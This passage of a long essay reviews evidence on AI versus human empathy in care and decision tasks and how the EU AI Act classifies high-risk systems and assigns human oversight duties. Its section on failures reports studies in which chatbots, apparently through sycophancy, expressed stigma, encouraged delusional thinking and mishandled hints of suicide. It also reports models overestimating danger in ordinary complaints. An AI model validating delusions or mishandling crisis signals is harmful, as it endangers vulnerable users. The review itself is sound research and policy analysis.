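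A second group of studies covers replies to real patients. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, pooled 13 studies from 2023 and 2024 in which raters compared answers from ChatGPT with answers from doctors, nurses and other staff, without knowing the source of each answer. Raters scored ChatGPT's answers 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which means a random ChatGPT answer would be rated above a random human answer about 73% of the time. The advantage was 1.03 standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.51 for the older GPT-3.5, though the GPT-3.5 result could be due to chance.

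This is a big difference, but I would not rely on its exact size, because the studies' results vary widely and most of them measured empathy with a single question the researchers wrote themselves. The only study to use a validated questionnaire found a difference of just 0.15. None of the raters was the patient who had asked the question, and most of the professionals were answering strangers, some of them on Reddit. Howcroft and colleagues identify only two studies in which staff replied to their own patients with the records in front of them, and those two disagree. ChatGPT was ahead by 0.48 on messages to an internal medicine clinic, while dermatologists were ahead by 0.99 on questions about skin. Two studies are too few to settle how AI compares with a doctor who knows the patient, which is the comparison that matters most for ordinary medicine.

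Length accounts for some of AI's advantage. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full answers beat those of the surgical staff, but its brief answers did not differ significantly from theirs. Doctors might well write as warmly if they had the time, but this may not help patients, since a doctor without time will still send a short answer.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, another review, found much the same pattern in eight studies of empathy. It adds less evidence than it seems to because the two reviews share some studies. In one shared study, 64 patients rated GPT-4's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors' answers 2.70.

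Crisis line volunteers are a tougher comparison for AI than doctors, because comforting people with words is more central to their role. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* compared GPT-4 with five trained responders from a Toronto helpline. The responders and GPT-4 replied in writing to the same ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. The 247 participants in this experiment rated GPT-4's replies at 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the responders' at 3.47. GPT-4 also scored higher among participants who knew which replies came from AI, but the gap was less than half as large as among those who didn't know.

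The responders were at a disadvantage because they normally work by telephone and were writing to someone who did not exist. The participants were also onlookers, and a reply that looks comforting to an onlooker may not comfort the person who receives it. This second objection is now weaker, because Wenger and colleagues describe a study in which people wrote about a difficult situation of their own and then rated the reply they got. They also rated AI's replies higher, including on how heard they felt.

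AI replies may do so well because most of them follow a common template. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sorted the language of empathy into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing what the person said, and compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people. One sequence of tactics fitted 83–90% of the AI replies, and 60–83% in a fresh sample, while people's replies were more varied.

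A good template is still useful, and many human counsellors have one. But a rater who sees a single reply cannot tell that it follows a template, whereas someone who talks to the same chatbot every night might start to notice. If repetition makes the replies seem less warm, experiments that test one reply at a time overstate what AI offers a regular user.

### The label effect

People value a reply less when they believe a machine wrote it. The largest set of experiments on this is *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. In the basic design, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. The researchers told some that another participant was writing it and others that an AI was, but AI wrote every reply. Participants who believed a human wrote the reply rated it as more empathic,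 by 0.34 standard deviations in the first study.

In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated that study as a class project with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect was 0.47, so there is no sign yet that better models eliminate it.

Whether a reply is labelled as AI or human matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that showed understanding of the participant's feelings got almost the same ratings under either label, but replies that claimed to share those feelings, or to care, were valued less when labelled as AI. This seems reasonable, because a machine can show understanding by getting the details right, but it can't show in writing that it shares someone's sadness. Given a choice between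 an immediate reply from AI and waiting for a human, many participants waited, some even when the human would only read what they had written and not reply.

The experiments show that believing a human wrote a reply is part of what people value, even when the words are the same. This supports Perry's view of what recipients care about. The experiments don't prove that the job needs a human, because no human wrote any of the replies, even the ones participants rated higher. The finding is a reason to have humans available for people who want them, and to be honest about who is writing, since a company could otherwise get the same benefit by lying.

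It also raises a difficulty for human review of AI drafts. The more participants suspected that AI had helped with a "human" reply, the less empathic they found it. Zhao did not find a significant pattern of this kind, though with a much smaller sample. If the pattern is real, people who suspect that AI helped write a reply may find it less empathic even if a counsellor has approved it.

### Treatment

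The discussion so far concerns expressed empathy. An outcome is what happens to the person afterwards, such as whether their depression lifts. A brisk therapist may get good results, and a chatbot that agrees with everything may get high ratings from someone it is making worse. For a care task, the outcome usually matters more, and measuring it requires a trial.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot, Therabot, or join a waiting list (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*). Therabot reduced symptoms in all three groups more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic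 Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Its users also said they could trust and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional.

The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, where people got no treatment, so it doesn't show whether a therapist would have done better. It does show whether a chatbot is better than nobody, which is the choice many people face. Staff monitored Therabot's messages, so the trial is evidence for a chatbot with human monitoring, and a company that dropped the monitoring could not rely on it. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists unrestricted access, at any time and place, among the suggested reasons for Therabot's success. Round-the-clock use also makes monitoring expensive once a trial is over.

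Later studies are mixed. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, a company that also supplied some of the study's authors. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. Those are large falls, but the study had no comparison group, and people who sign up when they feel bad often feel better ten weeks later anyway. The averages also include the 57% of participants who belonged to a group that did not respond.

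*GenAI-DBT* (2026), a trial from November, assigned 45 students to one of three ways of practising skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to handle strong emotions. They used a chatbot built for the purpose, a general-purpose chatbot or an ordinary web page, which is a more demanding comparison than a waiting list. Over 30 days, students kept up the practice in 71% of weeks with the special chatbot, 53% with the web page and 42% with the general chatbot. Their self-reported mindfulness and emotions differed less. With about fifteen students in each group, these figures could easily shift, but fluent conversation alone evidently doesn't guarantee that people come back.

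#### AI feedback against human feedback

The most informative trial for oversight rules is reported in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (October 2026). Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups, five of which took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy.

Participants rated their own symptoms every week. Four of the six groups also got written feedback on their exercises about once a week, from AI in two groups and from human therapists in the other two. Within each pair, the researchers told one group truthfully who wrote the feedback and misled the other. The fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth was on a waiting list.

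The five groups that took the course improved far more than the group that waited, by 1.23 standard deviations. The difference between AI and human feedback was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. This does not show that the two are equally good, because the confidence interval included differences larger than 3.32 points on the 68-point symptom scale in both directions, and the researchers had decided beforehand that a gap of that size would matter. They had planned for 480 participants but stopped early. Ten of the thirteen therapists were students in their final term, so the study mostly compared the AI with trainees.

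Before treatment, participants thought that feedback from a human would be more credible. But their beliefs about who wrote the feedback made no detectable difference to their symptoms or to the alliance, which is the bond and shared sense of purpose between client and therapist. The label may therefore affect ratings but not recovery, at least for short written comments within a structured course. Participants knew that the researchers might mislead them, which could have weakened the labels' effect. When the researchers offered, after the trial, to reveal who had written the feedback, only about 20% of participants wanted to know.

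In one trial, a licensed psychologist read every piece of AI feedback before it went out and changed none of it. The review might still have been worthwhile as a safeguard against a bad message. But the trial excluded people with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide, for whom a bad message would be most dangerous.

### Failures that averages hide

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) tested GPT-4o and other models of the time against standards of good practice for therapists. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions. They also responded badly to some critical situations, encouraging delusional thinking and mishandling hints of suicide. Larger and newer models had the same problems. The paper suggests that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may be the cause, and concludes that language models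 should not replace therapists.

Sycophancy would explain both these failures and the high ratings. Validating people's feelings is one of the tactics in the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues describe, and it is usually what a distressed person needs. Someone who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him needs others to take his fear seriously and to leave his belief alone or gently question it. A model that has learned to validate may validate the belief as well as the fear. Onlookers who rate replies to ordinary sadness would never see this.

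These results are from early 2025 and should not be taken to describe current models. The closest thing to an update is the set of crisis questions in Lv and colleagues' test, in which models graded how serious a situation was. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 72% right and GPT-5 got 64%, while several others got around half or fewer. Most models tended to overestimate the danger, for instance when a user complained about work but was looking forward to a holiday. That is the safer mistake, but a chatbot that treats ordinary complaints as emergencies will discourage people from mentioning them. The questions did not repeat the 2025 experiments and did not cover delusions.

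The trials are consistent with the failures because trials measure average effects, and a chatbot can help most of its users while seriously harming a few. Trials of this size can't rule that out. Even if none of 106 users came to harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, or roughly 30,000 people in a product with a million users. There is reason not to ban such chatbots, given their average benefit, but to keep a human available while the risk of rare harm remains uncertain.

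### Judging

It is less clear what good performance looks like in decision tasks. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already taken. The experiment simulates an appeal in an international war crimes case, and its four versions vary how sympathetically the defendant is portrayed and whether the lower court's decision fits precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced GPT-4o less than it influenced the judges.

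This can be read as a criticism of the judges. The sympathetic details had no legal bearing on the appeal, so the outcome depended partly on how appealing someone had made the defendant sound. Bloom's spotlight works the same way. Defendants with good lawyers will tend to sound more appealing, so a court that ignores the portrait treats other defendants more fairly.

The opposite reading is that the judges noticed something the rules leave out. Legislators and earlier courts can't foresee every case, and a judge's discomfort at a harsh result is sometimes the first sign that a rule has gone wrong. Posner and Saran lean this way in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), concluding that AI should support judges in ways that respect the value of human judgement, and should not try to replicate it. According to a Washington Post commentary quoted in University of Chicago Law School's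 *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result shows "either the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom".

The experiment does not settle which reading is right, because it measured what influenced each decision-maker, not whether the decision was correct. Using it to rank judges and machines requires a view about whether sympathy should count, which can reasonably vary with the task. There is little reason to weigh sympathy in an appeal on a point of law. In sentencing, however, remorse and family circumstances are often legally relevant, and a judge who ignored them would be making a mistake. The result is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4o would sentence, and weaker evidence of how it would handle the bereaved pupil's mark. It also does not show that GPT-4o was unable to tell which defendant was more sympathetic. It probably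 could, given how models of that period scored on emotional tests.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from several models with those of human judges, using the judges' average as the benchmark because nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model came closer to that average than the judges themselves did. This has some value for defendants, since the length of a prison term should not depend on which judge hears the case. But the benchmark favors typical sentences. If one judge gives a much lighter sentence because she has noticed something about the offender that her colleagues missed, she is scored as less accurate than they are.

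## How rules decide which tasks need a human

No major AI law requires a human wherever a task calls for empathy. That test would be hard to apply because the need for empathy often depends more on the case than on the task. Most of the essays in the bereaved pupil's class need only a fair mark, and the company that wrote the marking software cannot know that hers also calls for empathy. But the company has to know which rules the software must meet before selling it. Legislators therefore use proxies for the need for empathy that a company can check in advance.

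The EU AI Act relies on a list of uses, such as grading and recruitment, which covers most decision tasks but very few care tasks. Illinois law is based on the kind of communication. It reserves therapeutic communication with clients for licensed professionals, so its scope depends on where therapy ends and friendly conversation begins. China's rules are based on the kind of service, with special rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. These apply to a companion app but not to grading software, which doesn't imitate a person.

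### The European list

Companies may sell high-risk AI systems in the EU, but providers and deployers take on strict duties, including human oversight. Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first is through product safety law, which matters here mainly for therapy chatbots. The second, in Article 6(2), is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

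The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed account of how to apply the article. Annex III lists a few uses within each of eight areas, and the Commission reads this list as exhaustive, so being in one of the areas is not enough to make a system high-risk. For example, a university chatbot that answers questions about how to apply is in the area of education but is not used for any of the purposes listed there.

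Whether a system has a listed use depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents a general-purpose chatbot as good for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. Forbidding them in the terms of service would not help a provider whose own examples promote them. If a school takes a chatbot that nobody sold for grading and uses it for final marks, the school may take on the duties of a provider.

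A system with a listed use can still escape through Article 6(3), provided that it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group.
- It improves the result of something a human has already completed, such as an exam paper that a teacher has written and wants checked for ambiguous wording.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. An example is software that notices when a teacher has suddenly marked one group of pupils lower than usual.
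- It prepares for an assessment without making one, for instance by finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefit claim.

The Commission reads all four narrowly because the exemption is for systems that don't materially influence a decision. Software that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than preparatory work, even if an official makes the final choice.

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count. This exception protects people from hidden judgements, but in tasks that call for empathy it also means that the more a system takes someone's circumstances into account, the less likely it is to be exempt. A system that considered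 the pupil's bereavement and her earlier marks would almost certainly be profiling her, while one that ignored everything about her might not be. That seems right if the concern is the system's power, but it gives companies a reason to build software that uses less information about people.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. A provider that claims it must write down its reasons before putting the system on the market, and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can overrule the provider and fine it if they find that it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

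### Why adding a human does not change the classification

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, having a person approve each output does not take an AI system out of the high-risk category. Classification depends on the system's purpose, and a system for grading pupils has the same purpose when a teacher approves the grades. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also exempt them. The human's role counts only as evidence about the system's own task, for example that the task really is preparatory.

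In several of the Commission's examples, a human makes the final decision. In one, recruiters can override a ranking of candidates, but the ranking is the main input to their decision. In another, software sorts job applicants by risk after a background check, and an employer may set aside the "high risk" ones before anyone opens their files. Both systems are still classified as high-risk. If human sign-off were enough to change the classification, companies would have an incentive to spend as little as possible on it.

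The approach classifies software the same way whether the organisation using it is careful or careless. If one school has a teacher mark every essay before seeing the software's mark, and another publishes whatever the software produces, the software is in the same category at both. The Commission would presumably answer that the difference shows up later, in how well each school meets its duties. This is reasonable, but it depends heavily on enforcing those duties.

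The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, still expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so a company that departs from them will need well-reasoned documentation (*EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, 2026). The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the May draft still appears to be the only public version.

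There is still time to change it, because the rules have been postponed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those on the product route. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. Legislators postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

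### Sorting eight tasks

The table applies the draft guidelines to six decision tasks and two care tasks.

| Task for the AI system | On the Annex III list? | What falls on the other side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | Yes, if the mark counts towards a final result | Feedback on practice work |
| Watching for cheating in an exam | Yes | Checking homework for plagiarism |
| Evaluating job interviews | Yes | Scheduling the interviews |
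| Dismissal | Yes | Reminding a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end |
| Assessing asylum interviews | Yes | Transcribing, translating or neutrally summarising them |
| Triage of emergency calls | Yes | Transcribing the calls |
| Therapy chatbot | No, but it may be high-risk as a medical device | Wellness apps with no medical claims |
| Companion app | No | An app that infers emotions from voice or face, which is a listed use |

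For the decision tasks, the European Commission mostly treats software as high-risk if it evaluates a person, but not if it only handles information. If the mark on the bereaved pupil's November essay counts towards her grade for the year, the software that proposes it is high-risk. It isn't if the essay is practice and the software only suggests improvements. Software that tracks pupils' progress and alerts teachers is also outside the high-risk list, as long as it doesn't feed into grades. A school could therefore use software to detect that her marks have collapsed, and send a teacher to ask why, without taking on the duties that come with a high-risk system.

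The word "dismissal" covers more than an employer firing an employee. In one of the Commission's examples, an online platform scores self-employed tutors on student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality. A tutor whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks loses access for a month, and permanently if the low ratings continue. The system is high-risk because it can end the tutor's work. It is still high-risk if a manager takes the formal decision but relies significantly on the system's output.

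In asylum cases, software can highlight word-for-word differences between an applicant's two interviews and still be exempt, but it is high-risk if it labels one of those differences as a credibility concern. This distinction is sensible because a frightened person may tell a story differently the second time, and deciding what the difference means requires some understanding of that person. But highlighting is not quite neutral, since an examiner who opens a file full of highlighted passages may doubt the applicant before reading it.

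The Commission's treatment of exams is less convincing. It would exempt a system that a human invigilator uses to confirm a suspicion of cheating. The system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports that her behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission says that this improves a human activity already completed, but the invigilator is still deciding whether to accuse her. The system also evaluates her behaviour, which seems to be profiling. An invigilator who already suspects a student is likely to welcome a report that supports the suspicion, so this seems a poor place to relax the rules.

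Emergency triage comes closest to bringing a care task onto the list. The Commission classes a chatbot as high-risk if it assesses the severity and urgency of messages to emergency mental health services. This covers a chatbot that decides how quickly a suicidal man reaches a human, but may not cover one that has talked to him every night for six months. It is less clear whether a counselling chatbot is high-risk if it hands users in danger over to a human, since it must then judge who is in danger. If that made the whole chatbot high-risk, a company could avoid the classification by leaving out the hand-off, which nobody can have intended. The final guidelines should deal with this case.

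#### When a therapy chatbot is a medical device

A therapy chatbot is high-risk under the AI Act's product route if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I, and if that law requires an independent body to assess the product. For therapy, the relevant law is the Medical Devices Regulation.

Whether the chatbot is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*, a consultancy's summary of EU guidance, explains that the same software can be a medical device or not depending on the claims in its labelling, instructions and marketing. A chatbot sold to treat depression has a medical purpose, but one sold for "everyday wellbeing" may not, even if most of its users are depressed.

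If the software is a medical device, its risk class determines whether it needs an independent assessment. The classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts at IIa and moves up if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. According to Kiwa's *AIB 2025-1 MDCG 2025-6*, devices in class IIa and above meet the AI Act's conditions for high-risk status, but ordinary class I devices do not. A chatbot that helps decide how to treat a patient's depression would therefore normally be high-risk. The maker of one that only guides users through breathing exercises might argue that it belongs in class I or is not a device at all.

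So two companies could sell nearly the same chatbot to nearly the same people, and only the one that was open about treating illness would face the duties. DORDA's *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, from an Austrian law firm, proposes a stricter approach in which regulators would treat a chatbot as a medical device if it performs even partly like one. The firm also doubts that disclaimers can work, because a company that disclaims any medical purpose would have to stop its chatbot from making medical statements, which is difficult with a language model. British guidance on mental health software, *Digital mental health technology qualification and classification*, combines the two approaches by considering both a product's medical purpose and the complexity of what it does.

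Rules based on what a chatbot does are better for users than rules based on its label, because the label doesn't change the user's risk. They are harder on companies, though, because users can steer a general chatbot into a therapeutic conversation that nobody planned. A regulator would need to measure how often this happens and how far the company encourages it.

#### Companions

According to the Commission, AI social companions that work through language are not specifically high-risk, although one that inferred emotions from a user's voice or face could be. Inferring sadness from typed words does not count as emotion recognition, because the Act's definition requires biometric data. A text-only companion could therefore respond to a user's grief for a year without falling under any of the Act's listed high-risk uses.

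The result might be different if the companion were a doll. EU toy safety law is one of the laws in Annex I, and the European Commission counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health. A talking toy whose failure could cause such harm might be high-risk if toy law also subjects it to strict enough assessment, while an app that held the same conversation on the child's tablet would not be. This is an inference from general rules, as the Commission gives no example of a comforting toy.

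The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without a full new law, but Article 7 of the Act allows this only within the eight existing areas. Therapy might be added under a broad reading of "essential private services". That reading would be much harder to extend to companions for lonely people, so adding them would probably require new legislation.

### Criteria that could replace the list

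A law could set criteria for when a task needs a human and leave people to apply them, instead of listing specific uses. Five criteria seem worth considering. The stakes are how badly the person affected could suffer if the task goes wrong. Vulnerability is how hard it would be for that person to notice a problem, object or walk away. Context matters when important facts are likely to be missing from the record. Reversibility is whether anybody could undo a mistake in time. The last criterion is whether the relationship is itself the service.

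High stakes, vulnerable people and irreversible mistakes are reasons to get a task right. But they apply to running a water supply as much as to sentencing, and a machine may do the task best. Only the criteria of context and relationship suggest that a human has something to add. A law based on the stakes alone would require humans for many tasks where empathy is irrelevant, as Annex III of the EU AI Act does for critical infrastructure.

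Software might flag a student for repeatedly looking away from the screen during an online exam. She could lose a qualification, and she can object only to an institution with far more power than she has. The video doesn't show that her small brother was in the room. A mistake is easy to correct this week but much harder to correct once a university has given her place to somebody else. No relationship is at issue. Together, the criteria support letting software watch the exam but having a human talk to her before anyone imposes a penalty. Annex III supports a similar result because it classifies the software as high-risk, but the classification itself doesn't require the conversation.

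A harder case is a housebound widower who has talked to a companion app every evening since his wife died. Little is at stake in most of these conversations, but in a few his life could be at risk. He is very vulnerable because nobody else would notice if the conversations started to go badly. His needs depend on a fifty-year marriage that the app has no record of. The company can't undo months of attachment, and the relationship is the whole service. He meets the criteria more fully than the student does, so a law that simply added them up would require a human to talk with him instead of the app.

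But no human is offering to spend his evenings with him. The five criteria cover what could go wrong with the app, but not what he would have without it. They also count the relationship only as a reason to require a human, when it is just as much a reason to respect his choice, since whom he talks to in the evening is his own business. With those two points added, the case supports hand-off to a person in a crisis and an easy way to reach one at other times, but not a ban. The criteria are more useful for choosing the form of human involvement than for deciding whether a task belongs on a list.

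Criteria are also less predictable than lists. A small company can check whether an annex includes "recruitment", but it has to judge for itself whether its users are vulnerable enough, and two regulators might well disagree. One solution is for legislators to use criteria to write a list for companies to follow, which the AI Act already does in part. Under Article 7, when the Commission adds a use to the list, it must consider factors such as how vulnerable people are and how easily a result can be corrected. Those factors don't include whether the relationship is the service, which helps explain why the Act covers decisions thoroughly but contains little about care.

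### What the public wants kept for humans

Legislators could also ask people which tasks they want humans to do. In a survey of American adults in June 2025, Pew Research Center found that most opposed any role for AI in personal matters such as religion and matchmaking. They were more favourable to AI for heavy data analysis, such as forecasting the weather or developing medicines. These views roughly fit the distinction between tasks that depend on a relationship and tasks that depend on calculation, but they fit the EU list in Annex III much less well, because it doesn't include religion or matchmaking.

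The mismatch may not be a fault in the list. Even if most people dislike chatbots giving advice about God, that is a weak reason to stop a believer from asking one a question. A legislator needs evidence of harm, or an argument like role-reversibility, to impose the majority's taste on him.

People's answers to pollsters may also differ from their behavior. Some Americans who use chatbots for emotional support may well object to the practice in general. A preference for humans can deserve respect even when it doesn't predict results, as in the trial of feedback for social anxiety, but it can't prove that results would be worse without humans.

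For decision tasks, the larger problem is whom the surveys ask. Most adults have never had an asylum interview, and few have been through a dismissal in which software played a part. They have to imagine the human alternative, and may picture a patient official rather than one with ninety cases to finish by Friday. Asking whether AI should "play a role" also fails to distinguish software that transcribes an interview from software that decides whether the applicant is lying. Legislators might get a more useful answer from asylum seekers who had been shown both kinds of software and told how long a human would spend on their case.

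## The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act, step by step

When high-risk software proposes the mark for the bereaved pupil's essay, the company that sells the software and the school that uses it share the duty of human oversight. The company, as provider, must build a system that people can oversee. The school, as deployer, must choose those people and make sure they can do the job. If it chooses the pupil's English teacher, the Act gives her no legal duties of her own, but many of the company's and the school's duties concern her ability to oversee the system.

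### What the company builds

Providers must design high-risk systems, including the screens people use to control them, so that humans can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's online text, *Article 14*, gives the aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A company that sells marking software can foresee that a busy school will publish the marks without anyone reading the essays, so it has to plan for that.

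The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The company can build measures into the software where technically feasible, such as a screen that shows the essay beside the proposed mark and withholds the mark until a teacher confirms it. It can also specify measures for the school to carry out, such as having a second teacher re-mark one essay in ten. It can use either kind or both, but must identify them before selling the system.

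Article 13 covers what the company tells the school. The school must be able to interpret the software's output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must describe the oversight measures and what the software can and cannot do. Good instructions for marking software might explain that it assesses relevance, structure and language, and that it has no information about a pupil's life outside the essay. That warning could matter a good deal to the bereaved pupil, because the teacher would know what she has to find out for herself.

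Corrêa and colleagues object that this arrangement leaves most decisions about oversight to the company, which knows least about the classroom. It doesn't know, for example, whether teachers will check marks in a free period or at eleven at night. Article 72 requires the company to monitor the system after sale, so it can learn from schools and improve the measures later. But the Act doesn't require the company and the school to plan oversight together before the school starts using the system, as Corrêa and colleagues think they should. A company with two thousand schools as customers could hardly do this with each one, so flexible interfaces, which Corrêa and colleagues also propose, are more practical. Each school could then decide whether the teacher sees the software's mark before or after reading the essay.

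### What the school arranges

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The school must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A teacher without authority might see that a mark is unjust but be unable to change it, much as Ofqual's advisory group had no power over the 2020 exam algorithm. Training should cover the software's known weaknesses. "Support" is the vaguest of the four terms and could plausibly mean a technician to call, a head teacher who backs the teacher when a parent complains, or enough time to read the essays.

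Article 26 also preserves the school's freedom to organise its own staff and resources, so the school may give the teacher thirty essays to oversee or three hundred. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that organisations often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart might show that the teacher is responsible for the marks without showing that she has the training or the time to check them.

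The school has several other duties that affect the pupil:

- It must tell her that she is subject to a high-risk system.
- It must monitor the software, and suspend it and alert the company and the authorities if using it as instructed may create a serious enough risk.
- If it controls the data that goes into the software, it must make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative.
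- It must keep the software's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.

The logs may be the most useful of these for checking the school's oversight. If they record when the teacher opened each essay and when she approved the mark, they will show whether she spent five minutes or four seconds on it.

### What the teacher must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the provider has to make possible for the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For the teacher, they come to this:

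- She can understand what the software does well and badly, and monitor it closely enough to notice a malfunction, such as the same mark for every essay in a set.
- She can stay aware of automation bias, which means remembering that she is likely to agree with a mark because the software proposed it.
- She can interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "41, confidence 0.9", she knows what both numbers refer to.
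- She can decide in any particular situation not to use the software, or to ignore, change or reverse its mark.
- She can intervene or stop the system with a button or something similar, and it will halt safely. In this case, a safe halt might mean that unpublished marks stay unpublished.

Most of the list concerns the software and its faults, which does little to help the bereaved pupil. Her marks have collapsed, but the software is working properly, so the teacher has no malfunction to notice. The power to overrule is more useful because, under the AI Act, the teacher can set aside even a correct mark. Whether she should do so depends on the school's marking policy.

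The Act requires that the teacher be able to do these things, but not that she do them for every pupil. It therefore requires monitoring, and reviewing each mark is one way to provide it. In principle, a school could let the software publish marks automatically while the teacher watches and reverses the ones she disagrees with.

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, recommends more than this in its non-binding guide to Article 14 (2025). It advises that a person should usually validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend letting the system act first and correcting it afterwards, because harm to people's rights can be hard to reverse. This advice suits school marks well, since a pupil who has seen a humiliating mark will not forget it when the teacher changes it, but checking every mark takes up much of the time the software was supposed to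 save.

### Two people to identify a face, but not to dismiss a worker

The Act requires human review for one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people from a distance, for instance by comparing a face in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. Police, border and asylum authorities are among the most likely users, but the rule does not apply to them where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

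The Act's preamble justifies the check by citing the significant consequences of an incorrect match. This can't be the full explanation, since losing a job also has significant consequences, and Article 14 doesn't require even one person to confirm a dismissal that software recommends. Data protection law separately restricts decisions that software takes alone. A better explanation is that a second person is unusually good at catching this kind of mistake. A match is either right or wrong, and false matches are common in large searches. Software that wrongly matches one face in 100,000 produces about ten false matches in a database of a million. If each checker catches 90% of the false matches they see, one checker misses an average of one per search, and two checkers miss an average of one every ten searches.

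That calculation holds only if the two checkers make their mistakes independently. A draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on keeping reviewers independent, according to the contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. Two managers who review a dismissal are unlikely to be independent, because both will probably read the same file. They could agree that an employee missed six deadlines without either learning that his wife has died. A second reader would help if the first was prejudiced against the employee, but a single conversation with him would probably help more. Limiting the two-person check to identification is therefore defensible, although it leaves dismissal without an equivalent safeguard in Article 14.

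### What this gives the bereaved pupil

If the company and the school do everything the Act requires, the pupil will know that software helps to mark her work. Somebody at the school will have the power to change the mark, some training in the software's weaknesses, and a warning about people's tendency to agree with it. If the software starts giving absurd marks, somebody should notice and be able to stop it.

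The school still decides nearly everything that depends on empathy, including whether the teacher opens this particular essay, how long she has for it, and whether anyone tells her about the death. Articles 14 and 26 don't require the teacher to ask the pupil why her work has changed, or to talk to her at all. The school could assign oversight to a deputy head who has never taught the girl, as long as he is competent and has the authority.

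The company's design choices could easily determine whether the teacher sees a mark at all. If the software sends her only the marks with the lowest confidence scores, she will never see a low mark that it gives with high confidence, as it may do for a short, off-topic essay. The company could instead alert her whenever a mark is far below a pupil's usual standard, which would help her more than a stop button. This would probably be profiling, but that should make little difference to the software's classification, because software that grades pupils for their final results is generally high-risk already.

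A regulator might not be able to require such an alert. Article 14 is aimed at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an accurate mark for a grieving child does not obviously threaten any of these. The argument is easier to make for a pupil whose marks have fallen because of an undiagnosed learning disability, since EU law prohibits disability discrimination.

### Time, organisation and explanations

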